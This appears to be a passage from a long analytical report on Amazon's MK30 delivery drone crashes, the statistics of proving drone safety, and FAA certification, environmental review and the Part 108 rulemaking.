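During that pause, Amazon staged a harder test on an empty range at Pendleton. The MK30 has an emergency procedure called a safe contingent landing, in which it switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands. On 21 February, staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered over the cart. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then climbed without a command, began to oscillate, and was damaged when it crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation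 Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of the obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault, the sky was clear and the wind was light. In this test, the MK30 could not avoid the drone above it and the cart below it at the same time.

### Cranes, cables and gutters

In most of Amazon's accidents in service, a drone has hit something. On 1 October 2025, builders in Tolleson, Arizona, put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m., according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. An Amazon MK30 drone hit it at about 9:49 (NTSB, 2025). The crane operator stopped work to look at the damage, and at 9:58 another MK30 hit the same crane. The batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

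According to FLYING, the crane's boom can reach about 300 feet, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet. Neither drone avoided the boom, although about three weeks earlier the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) had described the MK30 as having detect-and-avoid technology and being "independently safe".

The second drone hit the crane at 9:58, nine minutes after the first, which points to another missing safeguard. An MK30 covers its longest outward trip in about six minutes, so if the second drone was on its way to a customer, it had probably not taken off when the first one crashed. Amazon either did not know why it had lost a drone or had no rule to stop others from using the same route. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested "a systemic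 problem".

Amazon stopped flying in Arizona the next day and resumed the day after, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2025). The company maintained that the drones had worked as intended, according to DroneDJ, and added inspections of the surrounding landscape to track moving structures such as cranes. These inspections rely on people more than on the drone, and they have to be frequent because this crane had been upright for less than two hours when the first drone hit it.

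Seven weeks later, on 18 November, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. It made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers. Amazon reported the accident itself, paid for the repair and apologised. The NTSB decided the event was too minor to investigate, but the FAA opened an inquiry.

In February 2026, an MK30 lost its GPS signal in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, drifted and clipped the gutter of an apartment building. It broke apart on the ground without hurting anyone, according to Carbon's account to the BBC, which DroneXL (2026) repeated. GPS helps keep a hovering drone in place, so losing the signal matters most near a building. According to Herrera, Amazon has since told regulators that its drones get weaker GPS signals at low altitude, and has asked to use a special radio frequency in some tests.

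Amazon's only British site had its first reported crash on 29 July 2026, when an MK30 came down in a garden in Darlington. *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026) reports that Amazon said the aircraft had worked and had touched an object. The AAIB opened an accident inquiry. At the time, Amazon could fly there only on weekdays, in daylight and fair weather, and make no more than 100 deliveries a day, so the crash happened under some of the easiest conditions Amazon works in. *Amazon drone service reaches 8,000 Darlington homes after CAA approval* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority still let Amazon expand its service in November, from about 600 Darlington homes to 8,000.

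The most recent crash resembled the one in Waco. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Jim Brennan, the customer, watched it start to climb. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," he said (quoted in Kimmins 2026, *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). The drone hit the wire, a fibre-optic cable, and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's roof and got caught in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut the power briefly to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating.

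A drone that descends straight to 13 feet and climbs straight back up should not hit a wire on the way up that it missed on the way down. Presumably the drone moved sideways while it was low, to find a clear drop point or because of the wind, and then climbed without checking what was above it. If the FAA confirms this, the missing safeguard is an upward check before the climb.

### New conditions or bad management?

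Nearly all of these faults appeared in conditions that the 2013 flight did not include, but this is not very informative because the flight included so few conditions. A more useful question is whether Amazon had already encountered the hazard, or had the safeguard, by the time of each accident.

| Accident or fault | What was new since 2013 | Had Amazon met the problem before? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor failure, June 2021 | Change to flight on wings | Yes, it had built two safety functions for it |
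| False landing, December 2024 | Software update | Yes, an older model cross-checked its sensors |
| Dust in sensors, early 2025 | Desert site | Apparently not |
| Cart collision, February 2025 | Hazards above and below at once | No, the test was meant to find out |
| Crane, October 2025 | Building work on the route | Yes for the second drone, nine minutes earlier |
| Cable in Waco, November 2025 | Wires over gardens | Yes, avoiding power lines was an early design goal |
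| Lost GPS, February 2026 | Flying low beside a building | Unclear |
| Darlington, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cable near Detroit, November 2026 | Nothing since Waco | Yes, a year earlier |

Dust best supports the view that some faults appear only in real service. Tests at Pendleton also could not have shown much about suburbs without added obstacles. The FAA describes the study area there as having "few to no trees", and an open range has few cranes or cables. But Amazon did put a cart there, and it could have strung a wire over a dummy garden just as easily.

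Better management could probably have prevented at least three of the accidents. Without any new technology, Amazon could have kept a second sensor as a check on landings, grounded the other drones in Tolleson when it lost the first, and dealt with overhead cables after Waco. The June 2021 crash is harder to judge, because tests are partly meant to find safety functions that don't work, and no published evidence links that motor failure to rushed work.

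Still, the identifiable management failures explain little of the total delay. The crane collisions stopped flights in Arizona for about two days, and the sensor problems stopped Amazon's service for less than three months. Carbon's rebuilding of the team may have added a year or more, though nobody has published an estimate. The search for an aircraft that could carry five pounds for seven miles took the longest. It lasted until 2019, under the manager employees remembered as patient and careful about safety.

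## How much flying does it take to show that a drone is safe enough?

A drone that has made ten perfect flights could still crash on a quarter of its flights. If its true failure rate were 26%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of making ten good flights in a row, which is not low enough to rule out that failure rate. Amazon's testers could fly an aircraft many times without meeting a fault that later brought it down, and any public demonstration contains far too few flights to show that a drone is safe enough.

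### The rule of three

The same reasoning works for any number of flights. Let *p* be the chance that a flight fails, and assume that it is the same on every flight. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

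*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a drone completes n flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 such flights and 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the flights alone can't show that.

The rule works for hours as well as flights. If failures come at a steady rate, *T* hours without one give an upper bound of about 3/*T* per hour. To show that a drone fails less than once in a million hours, a company has to fly about three million hours without a failure. A hundred drones, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than eight years to do that. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total, and if two occur, about 6.3 million.

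All of this assumes that the aircraft and its surroundings stay the same. Amazon's false landings in December 2024 followed a software update, so hours flown on the older software were a poor guide to the safety of the new version. Hours flown over an empty test range are also a poor guide to safety over streets with cranes and cables.

### From crashes to deaths

Most drone crashes kill nobody, so a drone can be acceptably safe for people on the ground with a crash rate well above one in a million hours. The usual estimate multiplies five numbers:

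expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a hit kills × share of people outdoors

Suppose that a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, which is 0.001 per square metre. The falling aircraft strikes an area of 10 square metres, half of the people it hits die, and a fifth of the residents are outdoors. Then

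0.0001 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0000001

which is one expected death in 10 million flight hours. These inputs are illustrative. They are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy, not measurements of any particular drone.

The number of deaths depends on how much drones fly. A million 15-minute flights a day add up to 250,000 flight hours a day, or about 91 million a year. At the illustrative rate of one death in 10 million hours, there would be about nine deaths a year, along with about 25 crashes a day. Delivery by car also kills people, so a fair comparison would subtract the road deaths that the flights prevent.

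A company can try to lower any of the five inputs. US rules for flying small drones over people allow two strategies, according to the drone law firm Rupprecht Law. A light drone can qualify if its impact would be no worse than that of a solid object carrying 11 foot-pounds of energy, or 25 if the operator accepts extra restrictions. (One foot-pound is the energy needed to lift a pound by a foot.) Virginia Tech's *Means of compliance* describes a test for this that uses the university's injury research to estimate how badly a given drone would hurt someone. A heavier drone can instead qualify with a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design after testing. The manufacturer then has to show that the drone is unlikely to crash.

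Delivery drones mostly need the second strategy. Matternet's M2 weighs up to 29 pounds and cruises at up to 45 mph, so it can carry about 2,000 foot-pounds of energy. Amazon's MK27-2 weighed 89 pounds and carried about 14,000 foot-pounds at 60 knots. A drone that crumples or glances off someone passes on only part of its energy, but padding could not make up so large a difference.

The population input is also a problem, because official density figures describe where people live rather than where they are during a flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2 gives the examples of a drone that crosses a crowded city along a greenway, passing over few people, and one that crosses an industrial district where almost nobody lives but thousands work during the day.

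The formula also leaves out fires, such as the one an Amazon drone started when it crashed in an Oregon field, and collisions with other aircraft. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that population density is a poor guide to the danger of a mid-air collision, because crop-dusting planes and helicopters often fly low over places where few people live.

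Even so, the formula greatly reduces the flying needed to show that a drone is safe enough. To show directly that a drone kills fewer than one person in 10 million hours, a company would need 30 million hours without a death. If regulators accept the other four inputs, the company only has to show a crash rate below one in 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours without a crash. But an error in any of those four inputs carries over directly into the estimated death rate.

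By the same formula, a drone needs more testing before it flies over a city. With the same illustrative inputs and the same limit of one death in 10 million hours, the test flying required rises in proportion to population density.

| Area below | People per square kilometre | Highest acceptable crash rate | Hours without a crash needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland | 10 | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
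| Countryside with villages | 100 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Suburb | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Dense city | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

### How the FAA tests small drones

The FAA's method for certifying small drones follows similar logic. In what the agency calls durability-and-reliability testing, the company must fly the finished aircraft for a set number of hours without a failure, in the conditions it expects in service. The FAA allows this only for drones it considers low-risk. They must stay below 400 feet, avoid open-air crowds and icy weather, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, and each pilot may operate no more than 20 at a time.

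The published criteria do not include the number of flight hours required. The FAA settles that number with each applicant in a "means of compliance", a document that sets out how the company will prove that it meets the criteria. *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), from the standards body ASTM, lists the general version of this document as available from the FAA to applicants. Outsiders can therefore see the principle but cannot easily check whether the hours are enough.

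The FAA changed its approach to testing while companies were already seeking approval. Its 2020 proposal would have let a drone fly only over areas no more densely populated than those its testing covered. After public comments, the FAA dropped population density as the measure, for the reasons illustrated by the greenway and the industrial district, and based the required flight hours on the operating environment the company describes. A drone that sprays crops in the countryside still needs fewer test hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city.

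The FAA counts four things as failures:

- loss of flight, when the drone cannot finish its planned trip, which includes any collision;
- loss of control, such as a spin;
- loss of containment, when it leaves its approved area;
- an emergency landing outside the zone that the operator has set aside for recovery.

A parachute landing in the wrong place is therefore a failure even if the drone comes down gently, but a brief loss of the radio link is not if the drone responds as programmed. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, the FAA replied that no percentage was. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that a company not automatically have to start over after one failure if it could find and fix the cause. The FAA did not add this allowance and repeated that the aim was a "successful accumulation of flight testing hours".

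Some dangerous faults are too rare to turn up by chance, so companies also have to cause them on purpose. ASTM describes tests in which staff switch off a motor at a critical moment, or cut the radio link or satellite navigation signal during take-off, landing and the change to and from forward flight. The drone may abandon its delivery, but it must stay under control and inside its area. If one pilot will oversee several drones, staff trigger faults in at least three of them at once. One afternoon of induced motor failures can reveal more than years of waiting for a motor to stop. However, these tests cover only the faults that someone thought of, and ASTM's minimum for most of them is a single successful run.

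ASTM also requires at least three aircraft, all in the final design, and some flights at the extremes. For example, at least three flights must carry 105% of the maximum weight, and at least three must reach the highest and lowest permitted temperatures.

By the rule of three, showing that a drone crashes no more than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of flight without a crash. Manufacturers of conventional aircraft can instead combine tests of individual parts with analysis of how the parts fail together. Suppose that a drone has two altitude sensors, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours, and that it crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in a million hours, and the manufacturer can show it with about 3,000 hours of testing on each sensor. If one failure makes the other more likely, crashes will be more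 frequent than this calculation predicts. In Amazon's crash of June 2021, two safety functions failed one after the other within a few seconds.

The FAA chose not to require this kind of analysis for the MK27-2 because it considered the drone small and simple enough to judge by flying it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the FAA's European counterpart, suggested that Amazon should at least follow a structured process for writing critical software. The FAA answered that this was more detail than it wanted and that passing the flight tests would give enough confidence. That policy is reasonable if a crash is unlikely to kill anyone, but a software fault that appears once in 50,000 hours could easily go undetected in a test of a few thousand hours.

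### The Matternet M2

Matternet's M2, a quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) that carries medical supplies, was the first delivery drone to complete the process. Matternet applied for a type certificate on 21 May 2018, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal. In May 2020 the company got permission to start durability-and-reliability testing (Muir, 2020, *FAA certifies Matternet M2*). Despite that article's headline, the M2 was not certified until more than two years after it appeared.

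The criteria for passing came after the tests. The FAA published a proposal that November and posted the final version on 25 February 2022 (FAA, *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*). It also had no noise standard that fitted the aircraft, so it wrote one for the M2 alone (FAA, *Noise Certification Standards*). Matternet (2022) announced the type certificate on 7 September 2022, four years and three months after applying. A production certificate, which lets the company build more of the approved design, followed on 1 December (Crosby, 2022, *Matternet M2 Drone Granted FAA Production Certificate*).

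Matternet said that the evaluation covered "thousands of flights" and that its technology had made more than 20,000 commercial flights worldwide. It did not give the test hours. If it made 5,000 test flights of 15 minutes each without a failure, that would be 1,250 hours, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure in about 400 hours. According to the table above, that would be enough for sparsely populated countryside but far short of what a suburb requires. The M2 is smaller and lighter than the drone in the table's example, so the true requirement would be lower. Even so, thousands of test flights can only rule out a rather unreliable aircraft.

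The FAA presumably knew more than the flight tests showed. By then UPS had been making deliveries with the M2 for about three years, and the FAA had examined the design, the manuals and the induced failures. The rule of three leaves out all of that evidence because it uses only the number of clean flights.

### Why most operators flew under exemptions

US carriers normally have to use aircraft with a type certificate. UPS could fly the M2 before 2022 because the FAA had granted an exemption under Section 44807, a federal provision for drones without a type certificate. In Aerospace America's *Matternet manufactures M2 drone for deliveries in health care, other industries*, Matternet's chief executive, Andreas Raptopoulos, says the exemption followed a "rigorous process of evaluation" and limited flights near people and buildings. Other delivery companies also used exemptions, and most never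 replaced them with a type certificate. Airobotics, whose drone collects data rather than carrying parcels, received the second type certificate for a drone in September 2023, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2023). The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) reports that seven drone companies held air carrier certificates by 2025.

University researchers funded by the FAA followed several drone manufacturers through the certification process for 23 months. According to their report, ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), the whole process was originally expected to take 90 days. After two and a half years, only a few companies had reached the flight tests, and some had dropped out.

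ASSURE blames both the applicants and the FAA. Most applicants were not aviation companies and had to learn how certification worked during the process, and the researchers noticed that those with an aviation background coped better. The FAA replaced project managers several times, sometimes took more than three months to review a document, and changed its templates after companies had filled them in. It also started asking for detailed drawings of every bought-in part, which some manufacturers had no right to use. One company that had supplied the military found the process too burdensome for a product the FAA called low-risk. The change in how the FAA set test hours also made it hard to plan a budget.

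The larger companies had the same trouble. Amazon applied for a certificate for the MK27 on 13 October 2017. By the time the criteria it had to meet took effect on 28 February 2022, Amazon had changed the aircraft to the MK27-2. Later that year it announced the MK30. Wing's Hummingbird still had no certificate three years after the company applied, so the FAA had to extend the application. The FAA did not propose criteria for the aircraft until February 2023, although Wing had been delivering to homes in Virginia since 2019.

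A certificate is also poorly suited to a design that keeps changing, because the test hours count only for the version tested. European regulators warned the FAA that long test programmes would discourage manufacturers from altering the aircraft, and the FAA replied that it was working on a procedure for changes. A company that is still fixing its drone every few months has good reason to wait before seeking one. The certificate also approves only the aircraft, so the company still needs separate approval to fly in any particular place. In July 2021 the FAA decided that the certificate would not cover ground equipment, such as the pilot's control station.

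Exemptions also have a safety advantage, since they let the FAA limit the danger while flight hours build up. The FAA describes its policy as "crawl-walk-run", in which small early operations supply data for larger ones. Zipline's plan for Dallas starts at 100 flights a day and grows to 7,500. Assuming 15 minutes a flight, flying 30,000 hours would take more than three years at the opening rate and 16 days at the planned higher rate. So a service gathers evidence quickly only once it is large, when a hidden fault would also do the most damage.

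### What operators publish about their own safety

The companies tend to cite total flights, deliveries or miles. Matternet has cited 20,000 flights, Wing a million deliveries, and Zipline's chief executive 40 million commercial miles. These totals are useful because they show how many chances there were for something to go wrong, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of failures, which Matternet's announcement did not include.

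Zipline has flown the most of the three companies, with 40 million miles. At 60 mph, that takes about 670,000 hours. If nobody on the ground had died in that time, the rule of three would put the death rate below about one in 220,000 hours. That limit is still 45 times the illustrative rate of one in 10 million, so even Zipline's record is too short to prove much about deaths.

Crashes are more informative because there are more of them. Press reports and official investigations describe five Amazon drones that hit something or came down during deliveries between October 2025 and July 2026, and Amazon had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by August. A return trip at the edge of the MK30's range takes about 12 minutes. At 12 minutes per delivery, 200,000 deliveries would take 40,000 flight hours and 900,000 would take 180,000. The crash rate would then be between one per 8,000 hours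 and one per 36,000 hours, a range that includes the one per 10,000 assumed above. This is a rough estimate from only five accidents, and shorter flights would make the rate higher.

The count of five is probably too low by the FAA's definition, because an unplanned landing in a field would be a failure in certification testing but seldom reaches the news. The delivery total also leaves out flights that land before reaching the customer, as Wing's sometimes do.

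Federal agencies don't supply the missing information. The NTSB doesn't investigate accidents it considers minor, such as the Waco cable strike, and the FAA doesn't publish all the information it receives, as with Amazon's test crashes in 2021.

Comparing these records with an official limit is harder in the United States than in Europe. When a commenter asked whether the MK27-2's tests were meant to meet a numerical safety target, the FAA did not name one. Many European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. With the illustrative inputs for a suburb, Amazon's estimated crash rate gives at most one death in 8 million hours, so Amazon could have had eight times as many crashes as reported without exceeding the European limit. The MK30 weighs 83 pounds with a parcel and might well kill more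 than half of the people it hit, but even if it killed everyone it hit, the estimate would at most double.

By this standard, Amazon's reported record looks acceptable at its present size. But the European limit applies to each flight hour and does not cap total deaths. A million 15-minute flights a day that exactly met the limit would kill about 91 people a year.

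## Which permissions did a US drone service need, and why did a general rule take so long?

To deliver parcels to homes by drone in the United States, a company needs an air carrier certificate, permission to use its aircraft, permission to fly it out of the operator's sight, and approval for each area it serves. The FAA built this process from rules it wrote mainly for aircraft with pilots on board. Since 2021 it has worked on a general rule for drones, Part 108, which would replace most of the individual permissions with a standard procedure.

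### The company, the aircraft and the airspace

Part 107 requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which suits jobs such as photographing a roof. If a pilot can see a small drone from half a mile away, one pilot can cover about 0.8 square miles, while an Amazon site serves about 175 square miles. The FAA can waive the line-of-sight requirement, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for pay.

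Delivery companies therefore applied under Part 135, which covers charter and commuter airlines. The FAA issues an air carrier certificate after finding that the company has the right equipment and can operate safely. Wing got its certificate in April 2019, UPS later that year, and Amazon in August 2020. The FAA's file on Amazon's exemption has a 2019 number, so certification probably took Amazon about a year.

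The company also needs approval for its aircraft, through either a type certificate or an exemption. To grant an exemption, the FAA has to consider the drone's size, weight, speed and abilities, and decide that it poses no hazard to other aircraft or the public. The FAA's *Appendix F Public Comments*, which answers comments on Amazon's Florida plans, lists the current exemption as No. 18601E, issued on 7 August 2025. The E suggests a fifth revision, which would fit with Amazon having changed its drone twice.

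Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight requires another exemption. US pilots must watch for and avoid other aircraft, and a drone has nobody on board to look. The company must either post visual observers on the ground or persuade the FAA that its detect-and-avoid equipment can do this instead. Amazon had this permission for its MK30 drone when it launched its service near Phoenix in November 2024. FLYING Magazine's *Amazon Delivery Drones Take Flight in Arizona With FAA Approval* noted that only a few firms did. By then Amazon had held its air carrier certificate for just over four years. Amazon was responsible for part of that wait, since it had replaced its drone in the meantime and had once failed to supply enough safety data.

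Even with all of these permissions, a company can't fly in an area until the FAA lists it in the company's operations specifications, the conditions attached to its air carrier certificate. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes this listing as the approval that ultimately makes the flights possible. Each new group of sites usually needs an amendment to the list, and the FAA must complete an environmental review before approving it.

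### Amazon's review in Florida

Amazon asked the FAA for six sites in Florida, including one in Tampa and one in Ruskin, a town to the south. Each could send out up to 1,000 flights a day between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., every day of the year. The FAA expected Amazon to build up to that number gradually.

US law treats a change to the operations specifications as a major federal action, so the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires the FAA to study the noise and the effects on wildlife, parks and historic places before it approves the change. The FAA must consider any harm, but it may still approve the change.

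A proposal's likely effects determine how much environmental study it needs. A proposal in a category that the FAA considers harmless gets a "categorical exclusion" and needs little further work. If a proposal is likely to do significant harm, the FAA must prepare a full environmental impact statement. Drone delivery normally falls in between and needs an environmental assessment, a shorter document that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare the full statement.

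The dates in the table come mostly from the FAA's decision on the six sites.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Consultants finish a report on the MK30's noise |
| 20 July 2025 | FAA begins consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service |
| 30 July 2025 | FAA consults Florida's historic preservation office |
| 13 August 2025 | FAA writes to five Native American tribes |
| 11 September 2025 | Historic preservation office finds no effects |
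| 29 September 2025 | Amazon shows the drone to the Tampa press |
| 9 March 2026 | Amazon starts delivering from Ruskin |
| 10 March 2026 | FAA publishes the draft review for 30 days of comments |
| 23 April 2026 | Fish and Wildlife Service agrees that harm to protected species is unlikely |
| 1 June 2026 | FAA signs the decision |

About ten and a half months passed between the first consultation and the signature. The wildlife consultation took nine months, compared with six weeks for the historic preservation office. The FAA did much of this work in parallel, but it could not have finished before late April no matter how quickly it handled everything else.

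Amazon was already delivering from Ruskin almost three months before the FAA signed its decision in June. Playa Tampa's *Amazon Launches Drone Delivery Service in Ruskin, First Florida Location* (2026) gives the launch date as 9 March, the day before the FAA published its draft. A resident of nearby Apollo Beach told the FAA during the comment period that drones already flew over his home almost daily. The decision nevertheless described Ruskin as one of six new areas. The FAA may have cleared a smaller service there separately, perhaps under a categorical exclusion, but this is a guess. Amazon also seems to have started before the FAA's decision near Phoenix, where it announced its launch in early November 2024 and the FAA signed on 19 November.

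The review therefore delayed the first customers in Florida by much less than ten months. Amazon had told the FAA that it intended to start in 2025, but the service opened in early March 2026. When Amazon displayed the MK30 at a Tampa museum in September 2025, it gave no launch date, according to The Minaret (2025), the University of Tampa's student newspaper. In August 2026, two months after the FAA had cleared all six sites, Amazon still listed Ruskin as its only one in Florida.

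Companies also need local permission. According to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, companies choose their own sites and must follow state and local zoning law. A city can't license the flights, but it can refuse permission for a launch pad in a car park.

Residents can comment formally in the federal process during the environmental review, but few do. The FAA received six submissions about Florida, from one resident, the city of Tamarac, Orange County (which wrote twice), an amusement-park association, and the two small municipalities that contain Walt Disney World. Tamarac asked whether drones would cross the city even if nobody there could order from them, and how they would keep clear of medical helicopters.

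The FAA answered that it has no power to regulate privacy, that "quality of life" is not a category in the review, and that it handles access to airspace separately. These answers are legally accurate, but they mean that the one step open to neighbours excludes much of what worries them. VAI's *FAA pre-releases FONSI for UAS drone delivery PEA* (2026) reports that the FAA gave helicopter operators a similar answer that year, treating their concerns about heliports and low-altitude traffic as outside the scope of an environmental review.

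### From one site to the whole country

By the end of 2025 the FAA had completed 23 separate environmental reviews of drone delivery proposals, all of which ended in a finding of no significant impact. The law firm Babst Calland describes each review as slow and expensive, and says the reviews often held up the start of service.

The reviews had some effect, since companies accepted limits as part of the process. In Amazon's reviews for College Station and Tolleson, for example, the plans included no-fly areas to protect wildlife and historic places, and the findings apply to the plans with those limits. Still, after a dozen or so similar results, the FAA had good reason to expect the same from the next review.

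The early reviews covered very small operations. In Lockeford in 2022, the FAA reviewed one Amazon site with about 200 flights a day, in daylight, five days a week. Amazon could fly only one drone at a time in each of four sectors. Modest changes needed new paperwork too. Zipline had to go back to the FAA in 2023 to raise its limit in Pea Ridge, Arkansas, from 20 flights a day to 100 and to fly after 5:30 p.m. In 2021, Wing needed a review before each of its pilots in Virginia could oversee more drones.

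The FAA then began to review many sites together. It cleared up to 25 Wing sites around Dallas in November 2023, up to 75 in April 2025, and up to 150 in central Florida a month later. In January 2026 the FAA's *Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Texas* (2026) covered 22 Amazon sites at once. That review took about five months from draft to final version, compared with less than three for the six sites in Florida, so the larger batch took less time per site.

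In July 2026 the FAA finished an environmental review of drone delivery for the whole country. A company whose plans fit within that review no longer needs an environmental assessment of its own. Its drone must be no louder than those the FAA studied, and its sites must be set back from homes and some historic places. Each site must average no more than 1,150 deliveries a day unless the company can show that the extra flights would add no more noise than the FAA assumed. The FAA had already tried this approach in North Carolina, where it completed a statewide review in July 2024 and used checklists to approve three companies before the end of that year.

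The national review has not yet removed the slowest step in the Florida case, which was consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service. The FAA is still negotiating a standard agreement with the Service, and until they sign it the two agencies will consult on each application. Historic places also require consultation on each application in states without an agreement. Future reviews should involve much less writing, but a company in an area with many protected species could still wait for months.

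### How the general rule slipped

In June 2021, the FAA set up an advisory committee on drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Its members included Amazon and Wing. The committee issued 70 recommendations in March 2022, including a new Part 108, according to Drone Pilot Ground School, a training company.

Congress grew impatient and set deadlines in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The FAA had four months to publish a draft and another 16 months after that to issue the final rule (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It missed the September 2024 deadline for the draft by almost eleven months.

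In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the FAA to finish the rule within 240 days. The FAA published its draft on 7 August. Counted from the order, as in most accounts, the 240 days ended on 1 February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted from the draft and arrived at 2 April. The FAA missed both dates. It could not have met the first, because four days beforehand it reopened public comments until 11 February. A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn probably contributed to the delay, as SkyTrade points out.

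On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Nobody outside the government could then see what had changed since the draft, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline in the 2024 act.

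That deadline, 7 December 2026, is much later than Congress probably intended, because the 16 months run from publication of the draft and the FAA published the draft late. If the FAA had published the draft on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026.

| Stage of the rule | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | June 2021 to March 2022 | 9 months |
| Writing the draft | March 2022 to August 2025 | 41 months |
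| Comments and revision | August 2025 to July 2026 | 11 months |
| White House review | From July 2026 | Nearly 5 months by 3 December 2026 |

### What the draft would change

The draft rule would replace waivers and exemptions with a standard way to qualify, with requirements that increase with risk. According to AIN (2026), an aviation news service, the FAA wants "a predictable and clear pathway" for routine flights, including package delivery. The current process is unpredictable partly because each company argues for its own exemptions, and one company's success doesn't automatically help the next applicant.

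A company would apply for either a permit or a certificate. Permits would cover simpler operations over less populated areas. Certificates would cover larger aircraft, larger fleets and more flights over people, and would require stricter safety procedures and a formal training programme, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. What a company must do would therefore depend partly on population density, a measure that the FAA had dropped from its certification tests after public comments. Amazon, with an 83-pound drone and suburban customers, would presumably need a certificate.

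In either case the FAA would still have to approve the area before flights began, though Part 108 should make these approvals more uniform. Drones would normally stay below 400 feet.

The draft Part 108 would also make the company responsible for each flight, rather than a named pilot as under Part 107. It assumes that software does nearly all of the flying and that a pilot's skill matters less than the company's procedures. The company would have to train its staff, keep detailed records, and protect its systems against hackers. Some employees would also need a security check by the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that screens airline passengers.

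Manufacturers would build their drones to industry standards that the FAA accepts, instead of taking each design through type certification. A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate firms that sell data services to drone operators, such as services that keep different companies' drones apart.

Much of this depends on standards that industry groups have not finished. The FAA expects the first deliveries under Part 108 one to two years after it issues the rule. Until then, delivery companies will keep flying under Part 135. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials also see the rule as a starting point for flying at commercial scale.

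### Who gives way?

The FAA had received nearly 3,100 comments on its draft rule by October 2025, and more than half dealt with right of way, according to the drone software company AirData. Drones flying under Part 107 must give way to all other aircraft. The draft would reverse this in much of the airspace below 400 feet.

Under the draft rule, a drone would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. Many aircraft do this continuously with a transmitter called ADS-B Out, and cheaper portable devices can do a similar job. A crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drone, except when it is arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

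For a drone company, broadcasting and non-broadcasting aircraft differ mainly in the equipment needed to detect them. A small receiver can pick up a broadcasting aircraft from miles away, and software can then route the drone around it. To find one that isn't broadcasting, the drone needs cameras, microphones or radar, which add cost and weight, and a pound of extra equipment adds much more than a pound at take-off. Under the draft, a pilot who wants priority could get it by buying a transmitter. On this view, it is cheaper for every aircraft to broadcast its position than for every drone to search the sky.

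Pilots object, with good reason, that they may be unable to obey the rule. If a light aircraft at 115 mph meets an Amazon drone head-on at 73 mph, the distance between them shrinks by about 275 feet a second. A pilot who needs ten seconds to notice the drone, realise that it is on a collision course and turn would have to be able to see it from more than half a mile away. A drone small enough to lower itself into a back garden is hard to see at that distance, especially against trees and roofs. A legal duty to avoid the drone would settle who was to blame for a collision but would do little to prevent one.

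The rule would most affect people who fly low for a living, such as crop-dusters and helicopter crews, and owners of older aircraft without transmitters. Vertical Aviation International (VAI), the trade association for helicopter operators, does not oppose the rule as a whole, but Harrison, its director of regulatory affairs, asks whether the final version will preserve "an equivalent level of safety for everyone already operating" in that airspace.

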